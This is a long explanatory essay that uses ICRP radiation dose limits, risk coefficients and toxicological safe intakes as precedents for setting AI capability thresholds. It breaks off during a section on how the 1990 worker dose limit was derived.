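# Radiation dose limits and toxicological safe levels as precedents for AI capability thresholds

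## What does it mean to limit a risk through something that can be measured?

A surrogate threshold is a limit on a measurable quantity that stands in for a limit on risk. Regulators use one when they want to keep a harm improbable but cannot measure its probability directly. In radiation protection, the measurable quantity is dose, roughly the energy that radiation leaves in the body, weighted for the damage it can do. In toxicology, it is the amount of a chemical that a person takes in each day. Since 2023, companies that build the most advanced AI models have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a model at which its developer must add safeguards or stop. Anyone who sets a surrogate threshold should explain why they chose that level. Specialists in radiation and toxicology have worked on their explanations for decades and have had to revise them more than once.

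### Why the rule does not limit the harm itself

One millisievert (mSv) of radiation is a little under half of what the average UK resident gets from natural sources in a year. If someone receives that dose and develops cancer two decades later, no doctor can tell whether the radiation caused it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains why in *Attribution of Radiation Health Effects and Inference of Radiation Risks* (2023). The same cancers have other causes, and radiation leaves no specific biological marker in them. Even if researchers found a marker, it could not show whether a small dose came from an artificial source or from the natural background.

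Counting cancers across a population does not help much at this level. According to *Effects of Exposure*, a page in ICRPaedia, the online encyclopedia of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an extra 200 mSv raises a person's risk of fatal cancer from about 25% to about 26%. If risk is proportional to dose, 1 mSv adds 0.005 percentage points. Among 100,000 people who each receive 1 mSv, about 25,000 would die of cancer anyway and about five more because of the radiation, while chance alone typically shifts the total by more than a hundred. A study would need roughly 300 million people for the excess to reach twice the random variation, even if the background rate were known exactly. The ICRP advises against using such calculations to forecast deaths, because proportionality is itself an assumption at low doses, but they do show why no survey would detect five extra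 deaths.

Thyroid cancer is a partial exception. *Distinguishing Features of Radiation-Induced from Sporadic Thyroid Cancers* (Karyadi, Bogdanova and colleagues, 2026) examined 560 thyroid tumours from Ukraine, 484 of them from people exposed to fallout from the 1986 Chornobyl accident in childhood or in the womb. In 139 tumours, the genetic change driving the cancer came from two breaks in the DNA, with fewer than 20 DNA building blocks lost or gained at each break. These tumours became more common as dose rose, and only three came from unexposed people. Researchers can therefore now identify a group of tumours that radiation probably caused, but they still cannot tell whether radiation caused a particular patient's tumour. An earlier study by Karyadi, Bogdanova and colleagues, *Distinctive molecular features of radiation-induced thyroid cancers* (2025), found the same pattern in 17 of 69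 comparable tumours from a database of people with no known radiation exposure, and concluded that a precise marker was still missing.

The obstacle is different with AI. Mass deaths from a biological weapon built with a model's help would be easy to notice, but there is no series of past cases from which to estimate their probability. That probability also depends on much besides the model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list the number of malicious actors, their capacity, their willingness to use the model, and how well society has prepared. They judge estimates of AI risk to be "still highly unreliable". Developers can test a model's abilities, so the limit is set on those.

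### The four links

A fully justified surrogate threshold has four links:

1. A **tolerable risk**: the highest level of risk that a decision-maker is prepared to allow in given circumstances.
2. A **model** connecting the measurable quantity to harm.
3. The **number** that results from putting the two together.
4. A way to **measure** the quantity, and a **consequence** for crossing the number.

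Let *f*(*q*) be the probability of harm when the measurable quantity has the value *q*, and let *R* be the tolerable risk. The limit is the largest *q* for which *f*(*q*) ≤ *R*. If the probability of harm is proportional to the quantity, so that *f*(*q*) = *kq*, the limit is *R*/*k*. If the estimate of *k* doubles, the limit should halve, unless someone decides to tolerate more risk.

Society wants fewer road deaths, but police cannot stop a driver for having too high a probability of killing someone, so they enforce a limit on speed, which they can measure. Many road planners start from the "Safe System" principle that people should be able to survive the crashes that do happen, which describes a tolerable risk without putting a number on it. They then use crash data to model how speed affects that risk. The International Transport Forum (ITF) cites a formula in which every 1% increase in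 average speed leads to 4% more fatal crashes. The Global Road Safety Partnership's *Urban Speed Limits Should Be Set at 50 Kmh or Less* puts an adult pedestrian's chance of dying in a collision below 20% when the car is travelling at less than 50 km/h, and at almost 60% at 80 km/h. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, lists the resulting speeds as 30 km/h where cars mix with pedestrians and cyclists, 50 km/h where side collisions are likely, and 70 km/h on rural roads with no barrier down the middle. The last step is enforcement, through cameras and fines.

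The example also shows the drawbacks of using a surrogate. A driver can commit an offence by doing 35 in a 30 zone without hurting anybody, and can still kill a child at 29. Rain, worn brakes and tiredness all change the risk, but the limit stays the same. The advantage is that both the driver and the police can check compliance before any harm occurs. The links can also fail separately, as when an accurate camera enforces a badly chosen limit.

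Radiation specialists relate dose to harm with a risk coefficient, an estimated probability of harm per unit of dose based on studies of exposed people. Toxicologists usually have no such figure for humans, so they divide a dose from an animal study by uncertainty factors, which allow for differences between species, differences among people, and gaps in the data.

A few bodies do much of this work. The ICRP, founded in Stockholm in 1928, recommends the principles and dose limits that many governments write into law. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) kept limits as only one of three principles, alongside justifying each use of radiation and optimising protection. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) advises two United Nations agencies on safe intakes of additives, contaminants and veterinary drug residues in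 food. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pollutants and pesticides and publishes reference doses, which are daily intakes that it judges to carry no appreciable lifetime risk.

### Risk, hazard, exposure and their units

A hazard is something that can cause harm, and exposure is contact with it. Risk depends on both. A strong radioactive source is a grave hazard, but behind enough lead it poses little risk to the person next door. Dose and daily intake measure exposure, so a dose limit caps how much of the hazard reaches a person. An AI model's capability is closer to a measure of hazard. A capability threshold marks how dangerous the model could be if misused, and safeguards have to control who can use the dangerous abilities.

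For radiation and health, the IAEA defines risk as the probability that exposure will cause a specified health effect in a person or group. Koessler and colleagues define it as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, which suits AI better because the possible harms range from petty fraud to mass death.

The IAEA also distinguishes between frequentist and subjective probabilities. A frequentist risk is based on counted cases, which is possible at doses of about 100 mSv and above, where epidemiologists can observe extra cancers in large exposed groups. A subjective risk is an expert judgement. The published figures for lower doses are subjective, extrapolated from the higher doses. A figure such as "5% per sievert" could be either kind, and the IAEA notes that experts do not always say which they mean. For now, any estimate of the chance that an AI model will contribute to a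 catastrophe can only be subjective.

Physicists measure absorbed dose in grays (Gy), where one gray is one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue. *A restatement of the natural science evidence base concerning the health effects of low-level ionizing radiation* describes how specialists convert absorbed dose to effective dose, which is measured in sieverts (Sv) or millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert). They weight the absorbed dose for the type of radiation, since some types do more damage per joule, and then for the sensitivity of the organs that receive it. Experts set these weights by consensus, based on scientific evidence, so the "measurable" quantity already includes some judgement. For X-rays and gamma rays spread evenly over the whole body, the figures in grays and sieverts are the same.

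Toxicologists express intake in milligrams of a substance per kilogram of body weight per day (mg/kg/day). Dividing by body weight lets the same figure apply to people of different sizes. At a limit of 0.1 mg/kg/day, a 60 kg adult may take in 6 mg a day and a 15 kg child 1.5 mg.

### Dose as a stand-in for risk

In *Low doses of ionising radiation*, a paper written for a UK government advisory committee, Harrison, Hill and colleagues (2024) state openly that "dose is being used as a surrogate for risk". They match doses below 100, 10 and 1 mSv to lifetime cancer risks below about 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. They add that the risks at low doses are uncertain and the estimates may change, but that order-of-magnitude estimates are enough for most purposes.

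Whether a radiation dose counts as "low" can depend on who receives it. In one classification scheme, a dose between 10 and 100 mSv is low for a patient having a scan, moderate for a radiation worker and high for a member of the public. The estimated cancer risk is the same in all three cases, but people tolerate different levels of risk because the patient expects a medical benefit, the worker earns a living, and the member of the public gets no direct benefit.

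Some specialists are less comfortable with using dose as a surrogate for risk. *Importance of Engaging in Dialogue with the Population after a Nuclear Accident* lists this among the "practical but unproven assumptions" of the ICRP's system. It objects when officials convert collective dose, the sum of many people's doses, into a theoretical number of victims and so alarm the public. It also rejects the opposite message that "no discernible increase" in cancer means no effect, because epidemiology is not sensitive enough to establish that. These criticisms don't undermine the dose limit as a rule for keeping exposures down, but they do count against treating the limit's underlying model as a prediction of who will die.

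### Three meanings of "threshold"

The word "threshold" has three meanings in these fields, and a good deal of confusion comes from swapping one for another.

In biology, a threshold is a dose below which an effect does not occur. Skin burns have a threshold because radiation must kill or disable a critical number of cells before any injury shows. Above it, a larger dose makes the injury worse. The ICRP calls injuries of this type tissue reactions (older texts say "deterministic effects"), and according to ICRPaedia, none are expected below an absorbed dose of 100 mGy. People differ in sensitivity, so the threshold is not exact. ICRPaedia's *Threshold dose for tissue reactions* (2019) defines it as the dose at which an estimated 1% of people show the reaction. Cancer is a stochastic effect, a type that can begin with damage to a single cell. A larger dose makes stochastic effects more likely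 but not more severe, so a cancer caused by 50 mSv is no milder than one caused by 500 mSv. For protection purposes, the ICRP assumes that stochastic effects have no threshold dose.

In law, a threshold is a limit that somebody chose. The dose limit for members of the public is 1 mSv a year, but nothing in the body changes at 1 mSv. Natural sources give the average UK resident about 2.3 mSv a year, and the limit applies only to exposure on top of that. Harrison and colleagues report that both practitioners and the public struggle to understand why planned exposures must stay under a fraction of 1 mSv when official documents also describe 100 mSv as low. This is puzzling only if the legal limit is expected to mark a biological change.

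In AI, a capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers action. Crossing it does not mean that a model has harmed anyone, and the developer may usually proceed once the required safeguards are in place. People choose where to set the threshold, as they do with a dose limit. A model just below it is not necessarily harmless, so it differs from a threshold dose. Whether danger begins abruptly at some level of ability is a factual question that setting the threshold does not answer.

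### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

AI policy has several candidates for the quantity to measure. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which extra scrutiny or duties apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop, such as the ability to give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit stated directly as a likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

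Koessler and colleagues rank training compute, capability and risk by how closely they track danger. Training compute is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before training starts, but it is a very imperfect proxy for risk. They therefore recommend it only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Capability is a better proxy but harder to test. Risk itself is the hardest of the three to estimate. Radiation protection involves a milder version of the same trade-off. The gray is a physical quantity that ignores which organ received the energy. The sievert comes closer to measuring risk, but it depends on weights that a committee had to agree on.

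## How does radiation protection turn a dose into a probability of harm?

The ICRP's risk coefficient for fatal cancer is about 5% per sievert. Taken at face value, it means that if everyone in a large population of all ages slowly received one sievert, about one person in twenty would die of a cancer caused by the radiation. No study has measured that figure directly. Specialists start from cancers among survivors of the 1945 atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, then adjust for age, nationality, the speed of the exposure and the severity of each cancer. At several of these steps the evidence supports a range of values, and a committee has to pick one.

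### From absorbed dose to effective dose

The calculation begins with the absorbed dose to each organ, in grays. Specialists multiply it by a radiation weighting factor, *w*ᵣ. In its 2007 recommendations, the ICRP set this factor at 1 for X-rays, gamma rays and electrons, 2 for protons and 20 for alpha particles. For neutrons it varies with their energy. Specialists then multiply the result for each organ by a tissue weighting factor, *w*ₜ, and add up the organs:

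*E* = Σₜ *w*ₜ Σᵣ *w*ᵣ *D*ₜᵣ

Here *E* is the effective dose and *D*ₜᵣ is the absorbed dose to tissue *t* from radiation of type *r*. The tissue weights add up to 1. Bone marrow, colon, lung, stomach and breast each have a weight of 0.12, and a group of less sensitive organs shares another 0.12. The gonads have 0.08. Bladder, oesophagus, liver and thyroid have 0.04 each, and bone surface, brain, salivary glands and skin have 0.01 each.

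Suppose someone breathes in a substance that gives the lungs 1 mGy of alpha radiation but does not irradiate the rest of the body. The weighted dose to the lungs is 20 mSv, and the effective dose is 0.12 × 20, or 2.4 mSv. The system treats this as equivalent to 2.4 mGy of gamma rays over the whole body.

The tissue weights come from estimates of harm, so they change when the estimates do. The weight for the breast was 0.15 in 1977, 0.05 in 1990 and 0.12 in 2007, so 10 mGy of X-rays to the breasts alone would have counted as 1.5 mSv, then 0.5 mSv, then 1.2 mSv. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Evolution of ICRP Recommendations 1977, 1990 and 2007* (2011) explains that the weight fell in 1990 because the estimate of total harm had more than tripled, which shrank the breast's share even though its absolute risk stayed the same.

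The formula also assumes that risk is proportional to dose. Without that assumption, one could not add 2 mSv from a swallowed isotope to 3 mSv from an outside source and use the 5 mSv total to estimate risk.

### Excess cancers among the survivors

The most important human evidence is the Life Span Study, which has followed survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings since 1950. Of the cohort's 86,611 members, 10,929 died of cancer between 1950 and 2003, and researchers attributed 527 of those deaths to radiation, according to figures quoted in *A message to Fukushima*, an essay that disputes the usual reading of the study. By that estimate, about 95% of the cancer deaths would have happened without the bombs.

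Statisticians estimate the number of deaths due to radiation by comparing survivors who received different doses, using a model of this form:

cancer rate = background rate × (1 + ERR)

ERR stands for excess relative risk, the proportion by which radiation raises the background rate. *Effect of follow-up period on minimal-significant dose in the atomic-bomb survivor studies* models the background rate as depending on city, sex, age, year of birth and distance from the explosion, so that a group with more elderly men, for example, is not mistaken for one with more radiation damage. In this model, the ERR depends on dose, sex and age.

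*Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation*, a review of the survivor studies, gives an ERR of 0.42 per gray for deaths from solid cancer (cancers other than those of the blood) and 0.47 for new cases. Both figures are for people aged 70 who were 30 at the time of the bombing. A dose of 1 Gy therefore raised their rate of death from solid cancer by 42%. If the relationship is linear, 100 mGy raised it by about 4%.

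The ICRP based its 1990 coefficient on deaths and its 2007 coefficient on diagnosed cases, which are more reliable than death certificates for identifying the type of cancer. For breast and thyroid cancer, the ICRP combined data on the atomic bomb survivors with data on several other groups of exposed people.

### From survivors to an average population

An ERR applies at a particular age, whereas a risk coefficient covers the rest of a person's life. *Conceptual Basis of Radiation Detriment and Its Calculation Methodology* (Ban, 2022) explains how the ICRP converts one to the other. For a dose of 0.1 Gy at each age from birth to 89, the ICRP models the extra risk of cancer in each later year, after a delay of at least five years. It multiplies each year's risk by the chance that the person is still alive and free of cancer, then adds up the results to age 94. Finally, it averages these totals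 across ages, weighted by the number of people of each age in the population. For workers, it uses only exposures between ages 18 and 64.

The next difficulty is that natural cancer rates vary between countries. Suppose a cancer strikes 8% of people in Japan and 2% in another country, and that a dose adds 2 percentage points in Japan. If radiation multiplies the natural rate, the dose raises it by a quarter in both countries, which adds only half a point in the second. If radiation adds the same risk whatever the natural rate, the dose adds 2 points in both.

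The survivor data alone cannot show which method is right, so the ICRP combines them. It uses only the relative method for thyroid cancer and only the absolute method for breast cancer. For lung cancer it gives the relative method 30% of the weight, and for most other cancers it weights the two equally. It then takes a simple average across four groups: Asian men, Asian women, Euro-American men and Euro-American women. The underlying data come from China, Japan, Sweden, the UK and the US, so this world average leaves out much of the world's population.

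### Why the ICRP halves the result

The survivors received their doses almost instantly, but a nuclear worker may take decades to accumulate a similar amount. Many biologists expected the slower exposure to do less harm per unit of dose. ICRP's *Task Group 91* page traces this to a "linear quadratic" model, in which risk has one part proportional to dose and another proportional to its square:

risk = *ad* + *bd*²

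If *a* and *b* are equal when *d* is in grays, the risk at 1 Gy is 2*a*. A straight line from zero to that point has a slope of 2*a*, but the true slope near zero is *a*, so the line overstates the risk of a small dose by a factor of two.

To estimate cancer risk at low doses and dose rates, the ICRP divides the risk per unit dose seen at high doses by a dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor (DDREF). It uses a value of 2, which halves the estimated risk for every cancer except leukaemia, where its linear-quadratic model already allows for the lower risk per unit dose at low doses. A US National Academies committee that combined data from atomic bomb survivors and animals in 2006 chose 1.5, from a range of 1.1 to 2.3. Experiments on cancer and lifespan in animals generally gave values between 2 and 3. The ICRP kept its value of 2, describing it as a "broad whole number judgement".

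### Weighting cancers by how bad they are

Most people with thyroid cancer survive it, while most people with lung cancer do not, and a plain count of cases would treat the two alike. The ICRP therefore converts cases into **detriment**, a measure of expected harm that combines the probability of each effect with its severity. For each organ:

detriment = *R* × [*k* + *q*(1 − *k*)] × *l*

*R* is the estimated risk of getting the cancer and *k* is the fraction of cases that are fatal. *q* is a weight between 0 and 1 given to non-fatal cases for pain, suffering and the side effects of treatment. The last factor, *l*, is the number of healthy years lost to the cancer, relative to the average for all cancers.

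The ICRP calculates *q*, the weight given to a nonfatal case, from the cancer's fatality rate, *k*, and a minimum weight, *q*ₘᵢₙ, using the formula *q* = *q*ₘᵢₙ + *k*(1 − *q*ₘᵢₙ). Vaillant, who helped to review the method for the ICRP, gives the minimum weight for thyroid cancer as 0.2. If a cancer with that minimum killed one patient in ten, *q* would be 0.28. Before the adjustment for years lost, 100 cases would then count as about 35, made up of 10 deaths and 90 nonfatal cases weighted at 0.28 each. If the cancer killed nine in ten, 100 cases would count as about 99.

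Finally, the ICRP adds an allowance for heritable effects, meaning disease in the descendants of exposed people. The allowance is a precaution, because researchers have found direct evidence of such effects in animals but not in humans.

Zhang's *Sensitivity Analysis* varied these choices one at a time and found that the DDREF, the fatality rates and the age at exposure each had a major effect on the result. The maximum age in the calculation and the minimum weight for quality of life made little difference. Ban also reports that a task group repeating the 2007 calculation found programming errors in the figures for workers, but correcting them left the overall coefficient at about 5%.

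### Three versions of the coefficient

The ICRP first quantified these risks in 1977 and has revised its estimates twice. The figures below are percentages per sievert for a population of all ages.

| Year | Fatal cancer | Cancer, adjusted for detriment | Heritable effects | Total detriment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1.0 | not published | 0.4 | about 1.8 (worked out later) |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 7.3 |
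| 2007 | about 4 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 5.7 |

Measured on the same basis, the ICRP's cancer estimate fell a little between 1990 and 2007. The figures people often quote, 1%, 5% and 5.5%, seem to rise steadily because the first two count deaths and the last is adjusted for detriment. The ICRP judged that the decrease had no practical significance and kept 5% per sievert as a rounded figure for general use. The estimate for heritable effects fell much further, after the ICRP adopted new data on mutations and stopped counting effects beyond the second generation.

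The fivefold rise in 1990 had more serious consequences. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, it happened mainly because more time had passed. Leukaemia had appeared early among the survivors, but solid tumours take longer to develop, and by the late 1980s researchers had recorded many more of them. The new data also contradicted the additive model behind the 1977 figure, which assumed that radiation caused extra cancers at a rate unrelated to the natural one. They fitted a multiplicative model instead, in which radiation raises the natural rate by a percentage.

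The difference between the additive and multiplicative models is large because cancer becomes much more common with age. Suppose the natural death rate from a cancer is 100 per 100,000 people a year at age 50 and 1,000 at age 75, and that a dose adds 20 deaths at age 50. At age 75, the same dose adds 20 deaths under the additive model and 200 under the multiplicative model. In 1977 many of the younger survivors had not yet reached the ages at which the two models diverge, so the estimate was several times too low despite a long follow-up of a large cohort.

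### What 10 mSv means

A CT scan of the spine delivers about 10 mSv, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxford review*. That is 0.01 Sv, so the calculation is:

0.01 Sv × 5% per Sv = 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000

If the risk of dying from cancer is 25% without the scan, it becomes 25.05% with it. Using the total detriment of 5.7% would give an increase of 0.057% instead of 0.05%, but the evidence doesn't justify that much precision. A DDREF of 1 would roughly double the estimated increase, and a threshold above 10 mSv would make it zero.

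The coefficient averages over men and women and over all ages, so the figure also cannot be taken as the scan's risk to any particular patient. Radiation causes more breast cancer in women, and children are more sensitive than adults. The detriment-adjusted cancer coefficient is 5.5% per sievert for the whole population but 4.1% for adults of working age. For exposure in the womb, the ICRP assumes a lifetime cancer risk of up to about three times the population average. A few people also carry rare genes that make them unusually susceptible. Effective dose involves further averaging, because the ICRP calculates it for a "Reference Person" with standard organs and sensitivities. To estimate the risk to a 70-year-old man, a doctor would need the doses to his individual organs and the risk models for his age and sex, and the estimate would still be rough.

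### Does the line stay straight at low doses?

The example above relies on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which assumes that stochastic risk is proportional to dose down to zero. Part of the ICRP's case for LNT is that radiation can cause complex breaks in both strands of DNA, which cells often repair wrongly. If one such cell can start a cancer, halving a small dose halves the number of such cells but doesn't remove the risk. The ICRP calls the model "scientifically plausible" and "prudent", and doubts that anyone will ever verify it beyond dispute.

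The survivor data fit a straight line reasonably well over the full range of doses. However, *Eight decades of research* reports that the latest analyses show possible upward curvature, for reasons not yet understood. Such curvature would mean less risk per unit of dose at low doses than at high ones. The shape of the curve also differs between cancers. Basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, fits a model with a threshold at 0.63 Gy, and oesophageal cancer fits a curve proportional to the square of the dose. LNT is therefore a claim about all cancers combined, and it describes some individual cancers poorly.

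Below about 100 mGy, the evidence from atomic bomb survivors is hard to interpret. *Low dose radiation risks for women surviving the a-bombs in Japan* cites an analysis in which Pierce and Preston found a statistically significant increase in solid cancers with dose between 0 and 100 mGy. It also quotes the EPA's view that researchers had been unable to demonstrate and quantify a risk below about 100 mGy. The statistical significance of a result in this range can depend on the years of follow-up and on how statisticians model the background cancer rate.

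That background is large enough to make small effects hard to detect. The number of people needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of the dose, so a tenth of the dose requires a hundred times as many people. By the calculation that gives 300 million people at 1 mSv, a study would need 3 million at 10 mSv and about 30,000 at 100 mSv. Adding more people also does not remove bias caused by other differences between the groups being compared. At 10 mGy, an ERR of 0.42 per gray raises the cancer rate by less than half a percent, and a slight difference in smoking between two groups could produce or hide an increase that small.

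### Evidence from nuclear workers

The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) avoids one weakness of the survivor data, because its subjects received small doses over many years. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) covered 309,932 nuclear workers in France, the UK and the US whose employers had monitored their individual radiation doses. Over 10.7 million person-years of follow-up, 103,553 workers died, 28,089 of them from solid cancer. The study compared death rates at different cumulative doses, leaving out the most recent ten years of exposure because solid cancers take time to develop.

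The researchers found an excess relative risk (ERR) of 0.52 per gray for death from solid cancer, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.77. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the whole interval is above zero. On this estimate, workers who accumulated 100 mGy died of solid cancer at a rate about 5% higher than similar workers with no dose. The estimated ERR per gray roughly doubled when the researchers looked only at workers with low cumulative doses.

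Smoking and asbestos could have produced a false link if workers with higher doses also smoked more or handled more asbestos. To check this, the researchers excluded deaths from lung cancer and from cancer of the lining of the lung, and the result changed only modestly. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* reports an ERR of 0.46 with lung cancer alone excluded. The check makes smoking a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because smoking also causes cancers in other organs.

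INWORKS is strong evidence against the idea that slow exposure is harmless, and it raises doubts about halving the risk. In a BMJ Group press release, *Findings should inform rules on workplace protection from low-dose radiation, say researchers* (2023), the researchers say they found no evidence that low dose rates reduce the risk per unit of dose. Results from other groups are more mixed. *Radiation dose rate effects* compares several groups with survivors who were exposed as adults or otherwise matched to the group. In an earlier round of INWORKS, the ERR per gray was 0.29, almost the same as the 0.28 for comparable survivors. Among workers at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, it was 0.16, compared with 0.46 for survivors, which suggests that slow exposure did about a third as much harm. Among people who lived along the contaminated Techa River, it was 0.6, compared with 0.5 for survivors.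 The confidence intervals are wide and natural cancer rates differ between the groups, so none of these comparisons is enough on its own to determine the DDREF.

The steeper slope among INWORKS workers with low doses also fits LNT poorly, since LNT assumes the same slope at every dose. But a threshold would make the slope at low doses shallower.

### The case for a threshold, or for a benefit

Some scientists argue that small doses do no harm, and others argue that they improve health, a theory called hormesis. A 2005 report by the French Academies supported a practical threshold. One biological argument is that a small dose can make cells more resistant to a later one. The ICRP accepts that such responses exist, but it considers their effect on human cancer too uncertain to include in radiation protection rules.

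*A message to Fukushima* uses the survivor data to argue against LNT. It points out that cancer risk turns downwards at very high doses, that a curve fits the middle range better than a straight line, and that at low doses there is no significant difference between survivors and controls. It adds that survivors with low doses had fewer cancer deaths. *The 10th anniversary of the publication of genes and environment* argues that the recorded doses are too low, because researchers counted only the radiation from the first minute after each explosion and left out a larger amount from fallout and black rain. If survivors received more radiation than the records show, each unit of radiation must have done less harm. The paper also objects to using people who entered the cities afterwards as unexposed controls, since they received some of the leftover radiation.

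The first two points have little bearing on low doses. The ICRP assumes proportionality only below about 100 mSv, so a downturn at much higher doses does not contradict that assumption, and an upward curve can still start with a positive slope. The lack of a significant difference at low doses is expected if the effect is small against a large background, but also if there is no effect, so the survivor data cannot show which is true.

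The objection about missing doses is more serious, because a large underestimate of the doses would make the risk coefficient too high. But it would not by itself create a threshold. If everyone's true dose were three times the recorded one, only the slope of a straight line would change. The argument about controls already assumes that hormesis is true, because comparing survivors with the controls would exaggerate the bombs' risk only if leftover radiation protected the controls. If it harmed them, the comparison would understate the risk.

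INWORKS is also the best answer to both complaints, because it used neither the bomb doses nor the Japanese controls. *Risk of cancer associated with low-dose radiation exposure* (Leuraud, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) compared the earlier INWORKS results with those for the survivors and found similar risks per gray. If low doses protected workers, as hormesis holds, some bias must have turned that protection into an apparent increase in deaths across three countries. *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection will have long-term consequences* (von Hippel, 2026) calls hormesis a fringe theory. A threshold at some very low dose is harder to rule out, because a trend across doses up to 100 mGy is weak evidence about the effect of 1 mGy.

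Scientists are still working on the question while regulators argue over its consequences. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) describes a US proposal to drop a duty that rests on LNT. The Million Person Study, a US project to follow a much larger number of exposed people, should narrow the uncertainty at low doses. In April 2026, an ICRP committee recorded that Task Group 91 had finished its report on low-dose risk and the use of the DDREF, and that publication was scheduled for the same year (ICRP, 2026). Another group is reviewing the cancer models behind the detriment calculation and expects to have a draft in 2027. If the ICRP changed its DDREF from 2 to 1 and changed nothing else, its risk estimate would double for every solid cancer to which it now applies the factor.

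## How did the risk coefficient become limits of 20 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public?

The first dose limits predate any risk coefficient. In the 1930s, specialists worked with a "tolerance dose", the amount of radiation that they believed an X-ray or radium worker could take day after day without visible injury. They mainly wanted to prevent burns and other tissue reactions. The ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991) reports that the annual limit for workers fell by a factor of about three between 1934 and 1950, and by about three again by 1958, when it reached the equivalent of 50 mSv. This implies a 1934 limit of around 450 mSv a year. Over time the ICRP also began using the limits to reduce cancer and hereditary disease, but it published no estimate of how likely those were until 1977, almost twenty years after the limit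 reached 50 mSv.

### 1977: a comparison with safe industries

According to the IAEA, the aim in 1977 was to keep fatal cancers and serious genetic disorders at a level that society accepts. For workers, that meant a level comparable with the risks of other industries. The ICRP's benchmark was occupations with high safety standards, where accidents kill on average no more than 1 in 10,000 workers a year.

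It then needed the average risk of radiation work. Where employers applied the 50 mSv limit, most workers received far less, and the average was about 5 mSv a year. With the 1977 coefficient for fatal cancer, 1% per sievert, the calculation is:

0.005 Sv × 1% per Sv = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 a year

That risk is half the benchmark. Adding the 1977 estimate for hereditary effects raises the risk to about 1 in 14,000, which is still below the benchmark. The ICRP concluded that the average radiation worker was about as safe as workers in other safe industries and kept the limit at 50 mSv.

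This reasoning compares one average with another, but someone who received the full 50 mSv every year ran ten times the average risk, or 1 in 2,000 a year. The calculation also does not justify choosing 50 mSv over a somewhat higher figure. If average doses stay at a tenth of the limit, a limit of 100 mSv would have met the benchmark for fatal cancer, and 70 mSv would have met it with hereditary effects included.

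The ICRP thought that the public would probably accept an annual risk of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. At 1% per sievert, the upper figure corresponds to 1 mSv a year. The ICRP nevertheless published a limit of 5 mSv in any one year. This limit applied to the "critical group", the people whom a source exposes most, and the ICRP argued from experience that it would keep a person's lifetime average to about 1 mSv a year.

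Specialists disagree about how firmly the 1977 limits rested on these figures. Roger Clarke, a former chairman of the ICRP, reviews the three sets of recommendations in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency report. He finds that the ICRP said little in 1977 about the basis for the limits and did not justify the risk that went with them, and he thinks it cared more at the time about cost-benefit analysis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and radioactive materials, adopted most of the 1977 system in 1991. It says that older limits came from implicit judgements about health, whereas the new ones came from a better understanding of risk, with the worker's limit set so that the risk of fatal cancer roughly matched the death rate in other industries. The arithmetic partly supports both accounts. The ICRP did test its limit against a risk, as the NRC says, but the test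 was too loose to explain why the limit was 50 mSv.

### 1990: the edge of what is tolerable

As evidence of higher risks built up in the 1980s, critics called for lower limits. The ICRP at first resisted. In 1987 it accepted that the risk of fatal cancer might have doubled, but replied that doses were already far below the limits because of the duty to keep them as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). By 1990 its coefficient for fatal cancer had reached 4% per sievert for workers and 5% for the whole population, and it had to reconsider the limits.

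The ICRP also gave up the comparison with other industries, for several reasons. Safety standards differ between countries and change over time. Accident statistics describe the average for an industry, while a dose limit protects an individual. The comparison had counted only deaths, not nonfatal injuries and illnesses. And the ICRP saw little reason to believe that society expects every industry to be equally safe.

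The ICRP replaced the comparison with three bands. An exposure is "unacceptable" if nobody should have to accept it in the normal running of an activity that society could choose to do without. It is "tolerable" if it is unwelcome but people can reasonably put up with it, and "acceptable" if protection needs no further improvement. The dose limit marks the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable. The ICRP admitted that these words are subjective and depend on circumstances. Astronauts, for instance, might reasonably tolerate doses that would be unacceptable in a factory if the only alternative were to cancel the mission.

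The ICRP looked for numbers to a 1983 study group of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of science. The group judged that a job with a 1 in 100 annual risk of death would be unacceptable. A risk of 1 in 1,000 could "hardly be called totally unacceptable", provided the worker knew about it and got some benefit in return, and the employer had done everything reasonable to reduce it. The group estimated the annual risk of a fatal accident at 1 to 3 in 10,000 in industries with a dangerous reputation and about 0.3 in 10,000 in manufacturing. According to Clarke, the ICRP decided that 1 in 1,000 was about the most that workers ordinarily accept and used it as the dividing line. That is several times the accident rate in the dangerous industries, although a cancer in old age takes fewer years of life than an accident at thirty.

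The ICRP then calculated the consequences of four annual doses, assuming that a worker receives the same dose every year from age 18 to 65. The last row shows the result for the old limit using the ICRP's 1977 data.

| Dose each year | Dose over a working life | Lifetime risk of fatal cancer from the work | Total detriment | Average loss of life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mSv | 0.5 Sv | 1.8% | 2.5% | 0.2 years |
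| 20 mSv | 1.0 Sv | 3.6% | 5% | 0.5 years |
| 30 mSv | 1.4 Sv | 5.3% | 7.5% | 0.7 years |
| 50 mSv | 2.4 Sv | 8.6% | 12% | 1.1 years |
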